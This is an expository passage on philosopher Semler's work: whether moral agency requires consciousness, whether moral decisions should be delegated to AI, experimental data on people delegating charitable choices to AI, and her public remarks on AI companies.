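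Véliz could accept all these examples. They show that people can understand a harm without having suffered it, but, as Semler acknowledges, everyone in them has felt something. The octopus example may even support Véliz's view, since a natural explanation of why people care about the octopus's suffering is that they have suffered themselves.

Semler therefore asks defenders of the requirement to explain two things. One is why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt it, is not enough to understand why causing it is wrong. Véliz's answer, of sorts, is that for a zombie "pain is bad" would only be another item on the list. Semler would point to a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. The two philosophers could agree about everything this zombie does and still disagree about whether it understands, so it is hard to see what further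 evidence would settle the question.

The other question is why having felt pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality. This seems harder for Véliz to answer. Breaking a promise or marking an exam unfairly can be wrong even if it hurts nobody, and it is not obvious how remembering pain would help someone understand why.

Véliz also has a practical worry that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them may escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent, particularly as Semler agrees that existing AI systems don't qualify, but it doesn't show that moral agency requires consciousness. Even if a machine were responsible for something, its makers could be responsible too, just as an employer can share the blame for what an employee does.

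### Motivation and the charge of dilution

One objection is that an unconscious agent might know what is right but never be moved to do it. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that people need sentiments as well as beliefs to move them to act morally. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, which in its hedonistic form is the view that people always act for the sake of their own pleasure. If those philosophers are right, people sometimes do the right thing for its own sake or for someone else's.

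This reply doesn't fully answer Véliz's point. A man may visit a sick friend purely for the friend's sake, but he might not go if he felt nothing for him. Semler's better reply is that a nonconscious agent can have desires, including the desire that other people do well. It might have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying those. But this depends on her earlier claim that desires need not involve feeling, so anyone who rejects that claim will reject this reply too.

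Another objection is that Semler has diluted the concept of moral agency until a robot can satisfy it. She answers that her robot fits an ordinary definition, since it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Someone might insist that an agent is a genuine source of action only when it acts consciously. Semler warns that this would also rule out much of what humans do, because people often act without conscious thought. But the objector can avoid this result by requiring the agent to be capable of consciousness without requiring each action to be conscious. Semler herself draws this distinction between capacity and exercise at the start.

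### How far the argument reaches

In the thesis, Semler calls the consciousness requirement implausible, while in the article she says that she casts doubt on it. She describes the argument as partly speculative, because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks that even if she has not refuted the requirement, its defenders now have to show either that a nonconscious entity cannot properly have the four capacities or that moral agency needs some further capacity that depends on consciousness. Surprisingly, she still ends by calling views that rule out artificial moral agents for lack of consciousness "untenable". Her argument supports the weaker claim that these views need a better defence than they usually get.

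Defenders of the consciousness requirement might also argue that every uncontroversial moral agent is conscious, so Semler has the burden of showing that an unconscious one is possible. But those agents are also all human, and few philosophers conclude that only humans could be moral agents.

One possible further capacity is the ability to represent oneself in the first person. Miguel Ángel Sebastián thinks an agent needs this to be aware of its own actions, but he leaves open whether the ability requires phenomenal consciousness. Others may appeal to emotion. P. F. Strawson connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and guilt, and David Shoemaker also treats emotions as central. Semler grants that her argument will not convince people who hold such theories, which is a large concession because Strawson's approach is among the most influential in the field. In the thesis,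 however, she notes that these attitudes might not have to be felt.

If she is right, people could find out whether an AI system is a moral agent without first settling whether it is conscious. This would be a considerable advantage because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, also deny that responsibility requires consciousness, but in a different sense. They argue that people can be responsible for actions whose main psychological causes are not access conscious. In one of their examples, a woman forgets her wedding anniversary. Reminders may have activated the memory without bringing it to her awareness, because she unconsciously ranked other things as more important. Her husband might then reasonably blame her for not caring enough. This claim is about particular acts of a conscious person, so it does not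 show that a being without experience could be responsible for anything.

King and Carruthers do think phenomenal consciousness is arguably irrelevant to the question, which is closer to Semler's view. They cite Joshua Shepherd's findings that ordinary judgements of responsibility seem to depend partly on whether people think someone has experiences. They reply that even if most people thought consciousness was necessary, that would not show that it is.

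In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, Bernáth (2021) takes the opposing view. He argues that most philosophers who think they can be rely on roughly the same argument, and that it does not establish their conclusion. Semler does not discuss his article in her 2025 paper.

### Could a moral agent fail to be a moral patient?

Semler's argument challenges the common view, reported in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that every moral agent is also a moral patient. If only conscious beings can be moral patients, people could blame her robot for breaking a promise to them but would not wrong it by breaking their own promises to it.

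The result depends on the first half of that conditional, which Semler does not try to prove. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses views on which an AI system might matter morally because of its desires, agency or access consciousness, even if it felt nothing. Semler's robot would have all three, so if any of these views is correct, the robot would probably be a moral patient.

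In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a conclusion of this kind. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without being conscious, although they don't think current systems do. The sense of justice is the difficult case, because Rawls requires people to act from principles of justice and not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret this to mean that the system would reliably keep to the principles even when breaking them would benefit it, and people could test this. The idea resembles Semler's regulative control, which also concerns what an agent would do in different circumstances.

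They cite Semler's article twice, once as one of several works that question the importance of sentience and once as an argument that AI systems could have capacities such as moral understanding. Their argument does not depend on hers. They hold that a political account of persons should be neutral between disputed theories of the mind, whereas Semler has to say what beliefs, desires and understanding are. Semler thanks Lazar for comments on her article, so the citations are weak evidence of how philosophers in general have received it.

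On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, an unconscious artificial agent with both powers could make claims on others, and people would have to justify how they treat it. Semler leaves open the possibility that people would owe such an agent nothing for its own sake. Which view is right depends largely on whether life can go well or badly for a being that has goals but no experiences.

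## Should AI make moral decisions? Semler's argument and public views

In November 2024, Semler gave a seminar to MINT, one of her research groups. MINT announced it as a talk on why we shouldn't deploy autonomous weapons, but the argument, which is also chapter 6 of her thesis, is more general. People who oppose such weapons, or oppose replacing judges with algorithms, often argue that AI systems are not moral agents. Semler agrees that existing systems are not, but thinks it is often unclear why that should matter if their decisions are as good as a person's. She answers that delegating a decision to an AI system can turn what should be a moral action into mere behaviour.

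### The delegation argument

In Semler's example, an executive named Camilla has to fire one of two employees because of budget cuts. There is a right answer, but she doesn't have time to find it, and company policy lets her delegate. She could flip a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The coin is unreliable and is not a moral agent. The assistant manager is reliable and is a moral agent, so Camilla may delegate to him. The AI system is reliable but is not a moral agent. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the AI would both pick the person Camilla would have picked and supply good reasons, so any remaining objection to the AI can't be about accuracy.

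Suppose Fabiana is chosen to be fired. If the assistant chose her, he acted on his beliefs, desires and intentions. The AI has none of these, so its selection is mere behaviour. Semler's other premises are that choosing whom to fire should be a moral action, and that it is wrong to replace a moral action with mere behaviour. She defends them by asking what Fabiana and Camilla would each lose.

If the AI made the decision, Fabiana would lose the possibility of being wronged by it. Semler compares her to Marcel, who breaks his arm in a fall. If an angry passer-by pushed him, he can demand an apology, compensation and acknowledgement that he was a victim, but he has nobody to make demands of if the wind knocked him over. Fabiana could make the same demands of the assistant if he chose unfairly, but not of the AI.

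One could object that it is better to be harmed without also being wronged. Semler replies that Fabiana's right to a fair decision is trivial if nothing could violate it, because then nothing could respect it either. Similarly, people who never make promises never break any, but everyone would be worse off without promises. The comparison has a weakness, because people value promises mainly for being able to rely on them, and Fabiana mainly wants her right to secure a fair decision, which the AI is as likely to give her as the assistant is.

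Camilla's loss is easier to see on a larger scale. Semler imagines a world of "Moral Shrinking", in which people hand nearly all their moral decisions to accurate AI systems and do little except set the systems up. She thinks this world would be worse than ours even if people took full responsibility for the results, because moral action is valuable for its own sake. Similarly, someone who avoids relationships will never have their heart broken, but misses something that matters. She does not claim that more moral action is always better. For example, making 101 promises is not better than making 100.

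There are also instrumental reasons to keep making moral decisions. People who stop may lose the skill, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, and may grow distant from the people their decisions affect. These reasons count little against a single delegation, since handing over one firing decision would barely affect Camilla's skill. The case against her choice depends mostly on the value of moral action itself and on what she owes Fabiana.

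Semler accepts some delegation. She sees nothing wrong with letting an AI calendar decide whose meeting comes first, because little is at stake. The person affected may also waive the opportunity to be wronged, as Fabiana might if she preferred the AI or cared only about compensation. Semler allows that it may occasionally be better to delegate what John Danaher calls a tragic choice, where every option leaves some wrong behind. But she thinks that people should generally keep difficult, high-stakes decisions, and that a general prohibition is reasonable for autonomous weapons. PhilPeople lists no separate publication of the chapter.

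### A judge and an algorithm

Semler mentions judges but does not discuss them in detail, though the argument easily extends to them. Suppose a court replaces a sentencing judge with an equally accurate algorithm, and the algorithm gives a burglar four years in prison when two would have been fair. A judge who did this would have violated a duty to him. The algorithm has no duties, so on Semler's view its decision harms the burglar but does not wrong him.

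Even a burglar who received the right sentence could complain that the court used an algorithm, so this complaint doesn't explain what is wrong with the extra two years. Semler makes the same point about Fabiana. She says that Camilla is responsible for choosing to delegate the decision, but not for firing Fabiana. Choosing to delegate is also an easier moral decision than choosing whom to fire, so Camilla's moral domain still shrinks.

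This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Semler counts it as delegation if Camilla merely commits herself to following the result, and says that the difference between delegating and deferring doesn't matter. But if Camilla follows the AI's recommendation, she herself intentionally fires Fabiana. Someone who fires the wrong employee on a coin toss has treated that employee unfairly, and most people would not say that the only wrong was tossing the coin.

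Fabiana could also complain about the company. In chapter 7 Semler accepts that companies can be moral agents, and if so, Fabiana's employer has fired her whichever method it used to choose. The burglar could say something similar about the state. Semler does not consider this objection in chapter 6. She could answer that the selection was still nobody's action, but she would need to explain how much of a decision an agent has to make for the result to count as its own.

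The argument also doesn't settle what to do if the algorithm is more accurate than the judge. Semler says there can be moral reasons against using a more accurate system, but her central case assumes equal accuracy, and she gives no way to weigh those reasons against better accuracy. If judges gave unjust sentences to 100 of every 1,000 defendants and an algorithm did so to 20, switching would spare 80 people an unjust sentence, but the other 20 could not say a judge had wronged them. It is hard to believe that this loss outweighs the benefit. Semler treats high stakes as a reason to keep a decision in human hands, but they also make every mistake worse. Her rule about waivers partly solves the problem, since defendants could choose the algorithm for themselves, but the burglar's victim also has an interest in a fair sentence.

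*Black Box Deployed* (2025) defends a more permissive standard. It argues that developers can deploy a language model responsibly without first establishing that it has genuine moral understanding, and proposes judging the model's moral competence by its behaviour. Semler considers the related idea that simulated moral agency might be enough for moral action, and replies that simulating an action is different from performing it, just as an actor does not commit his character's crimes. That seems right, but *Black Box Deployed* sets aside whether such systems are really moral agents, so the disagreement is about whether to insist on genuine moral action when a simulation gives equally good results.

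### Do people hand over moral decisions?

Moral Shrinking would be unlikely if people refused to let machines make moral decisions, and earlier research suggested that they dislike the idea. Most of those studies asked about hypothetical cases or decisions that someone else would make. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, instead gave people a real decision and the option of handing it to a machine.

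Participants could direct $5 to a charity that would provide one child with a mosquito net, or $7 to another that would provide seven children with vitamin A supplements. The net was the default. The researchers carried out the decision for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some could delegate the decision to another participant, whose own choice would then count, and others could delegate it to an AI system they knew almost nothing about. Those who delegated would not learn which charity received the money.

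The two experiments had 5,639 participants in total. In the first, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the option was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with about 4,800 people from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person. Delegation to AI in the second experiment was higher when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a person was lower (15.9%, compared with 20.7%). Hypothetical questions may therefore understate people's willingness to delegate to AI.

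Hüholt and Szech think that AI gives people a convenient way to avoid responsibility. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, though they had no information about how good it was. Only 4% of those who delegated to a person gave this reason, and that group more often said they wanted to hand over responsibility. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to AI rated its moral capability at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. When the available delegate was a person, the ratings did not differ between real and hypothetical decisions. This pattern fits the idea that people adjust their beliefs to justify delegating, but the effect is small and other explanations are possible.

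The second experiment supports Semler's concern about difficult decisions. Of those who found the choice very difficult, 41% delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI. But most people decided for themselves, and the alternative to the AI was a stranger, whereas Camilla's assistant has a good record. Both charities were also good, so choosing either probably would not have wronged anyone. The experiments do not show that an executive would prefer an AI to a trusted colleague when someone's job is at stake.

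It may also matter whether a person has already made the decision. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposes that people who avoid AI as a moral judge may favour it for upholding moral rules in decisions someone else has made, because human enforcers have biases and conflicts of interest. Semler's argument is weaker against this use if applying the rules takes little further moral judgement.

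### Moral agents that feel nothing

Semler thinks developers could in principle build full moral agents that are not conscious, and in Chapter 7 of the thesis supposes that they have. Such agents would really act, so the argument about mere behaviour no longer applies. Semler still rejects the view that people should be indifferent between a human and an artificial moral agent who are equally competent, as they would be between two equally good doctors. Semler calls this view Indifference.

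Semler contrasts two cases. In one, a mechanic has to decide whether to move Mel up the queue because Mel needs to get home to a sick cat. In the other, a military commander has to decide whether to send Eleanor, a front-line soldier, on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks it doesn't matter whether the mechanic is human, as long as it weighs everyone's claims properly. But it does seem to matter whether the commander is human, even if an artificial commander would consider everything a human would.

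She explains the difference by two asymmetries, one in moral status and one in emotion. On her view of moral patients, an artificial agent would have obligations to humans, but humans would have none to it. The agent could also know that betrayal hurts, but it could not feel hurt, guilty or sorry.

Both asymmetries limit the relationships people could have with such agents. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, their relationship is not authentic, however well he acts, and Semler thinks the same would be true of a machine that acted as if it loved someone. She discusses users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who say they love it while knowing it feels nothing. Their feelings are real, and the chatbot may do them good, but she compares the relationship to a fan's one-sided attachment to a celebrity. A full artificial moral agent could do more, such as keep a secret because it took its obligation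 seriously, but it still could not be a friend.

They also affect how people could hold the agent responsible. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, since it can accept fault, make amends and change its ways. Semler agrees but thinks that people sometimes want more. After an oil spill, they may want somebody to feel terrible, which the company cannot do. An artificial commander who sent Eleanor to her death for no good reason would leave people similarly dissatisfied if all they could do was reprogram it.

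Semler accepts a strange consequence of the argument. Because nothing can wrong an artificial agent, people could punish it in whatever way worked best, including destroying it or punishing it for something it had not done. But if the agent has no interests to harm, it is unclear in what sense this would be punishment.

Semler is firmest about juries. A jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's peers, and she argues that an agent with neither moral status nor feelings is not a full peer, even though artificial jurors might be more impartial. She also draws on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's idea that some decisions should be made by those who could be subject to such decisions themselves. Unlike a human juror, who could one day be a defendant, an artificial juror would not be subject to the same judgement.

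Doctors are a mixed case. An artificial doctor might be fine for a screening, but a patient in long-term treatment may want a doctor who feels the gravity of the situation. Semler is open to letting the answer depend on the patient's preferences. She does not address how her emphasis on feeling applies to humans who feel little guilt or empathy. If a juror or commander must be able to feel these things, such people might be unsuitable too. She could reply that they at least have moral status, but her argument would then rest mostly on the first asymmetry.

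In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, a one-page conference version of the chapter, Semler (2025) reformulated Indifference as the claim that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one. This makes it clearer that she does not object to machines as such. It also makes Indifference easier to refute, because a single reason to prefer the conscious agent is enough, even if other reasons outweigh it. Semler nevertheless concludes in the published abstract that there are grounds for *requiring* humans to make certain decisions, which takes more than showing that people have some reason to prefer human decision-makers.

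Semler argues that the restrictions already apply, because existing AI systems have neither moral status nor feelings. She concludes that developers should not aim to build AI jurors or commanders, though AI mechanics, and AI doctors for some purposes, may be worth pursuing. She leaves open whether anyone has a *right* to a human decision. Companies are a precedent for non-conscious moral agents with a limited role, since they don't serve on juries and their executives often accept blame personally. She returned to corporate agency in July 2025, when the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the programme of an Oxford workshop, listed her as commentator on Harry Weir-McAndrew's critique of the idea.

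### Public views

In her thesis, Semler warned against general statements that AI should not make moral decisions. She took a stricter line on the Machine Ethics podcast, which she and Byford recorded in New York in November 2025. There she said that people should reserve such decisions for humans for now, and perhaps in the future too. She would hand over a decision if efficiency were all that mattered, but she thinks very few decisions are like that.

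Byford asked about software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Semler answered that even if developers removed all the bias, a bail decision would involve more than a probability. It matters that somebody is responsible for the decision and recognises the defendant as a person. This answer goes beyond chapter 6, which is mainly about what the defendant could complain of afterwards, and applies chapter 7's concern with relationships to systems already in use. A judge who rushes a hearing may not offer much recognition either, but a defendant can reasonably expect it of a judge.

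Semler also explained why anyone would want to build moral agents, drawing on a paper she was still writing. There is little point in an AI system if somebody has to check everything it does, so companies want their systems to work autonomously. But most decisions involve values, and nobody can neatly separate the moral part from the rest. A system that works without much supervision therefore has to be good at morality. If developers can't achieve this, companies must either deploy the systems anyway and accept the harm, or limit what the systems do. She thinks companies already face this choice with chatbots, because a model that cannot truly reason about morality cannot be fully safe.

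That argument differs from the one in the thesis, where she assumes for the sake of argument that the AI decides as well as a person. It has more practical force if its factual premise is true, but is also easier to refute. A system might reliably avoid harm without understanding why harm is wrong, and the more reliable such systems become, the more Semler has to depend on the argument in chapter 6. The Uehiro Oxford Institute says her research since she moved to Birkbeck is about how AI systems can and should be used in the moral domain, so the two arguments remain central to her work.

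In the conversation, Semler offered no test for whether a machine is conscious, but she was more optimistic about testing for moral agency. She said researchers can look for the internal representations that some theories of mind require, and can check whether a system consistently picks out what matters morally in a situation. The only method she knows works for creating a moral agent, she said, is to have a child and raise it. She worried that companies have an incentive to make chatbots seem human, and said it was not surprising that some users become confused or even develop serious mental health problems.

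Semler thinks clear values can help a company do well, and she does not see the role of ethicists as policing business. Many companies have published principles that mention transparency, privacy and autonomy. She would like them to bring in ethicists to work out what these words mean and what to do when the principles conflict with each other or with commercial goals. She was hopeful about such collaboration but did not predict it would happen.

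She was less hopeful about leaving the matter to the companies. They are not elected or accountable to the public as a government is, and she called it naive to expect them to act for everyone's benefit under market pressure. She added that even a well-meaning company may struggle to foresee the effects of a product it releases quickly and on a huge scale. Her greatest fear about AI is that it will slowly erode human autonomy as the decisions of large technology companies increasingly shape people's behaviour.
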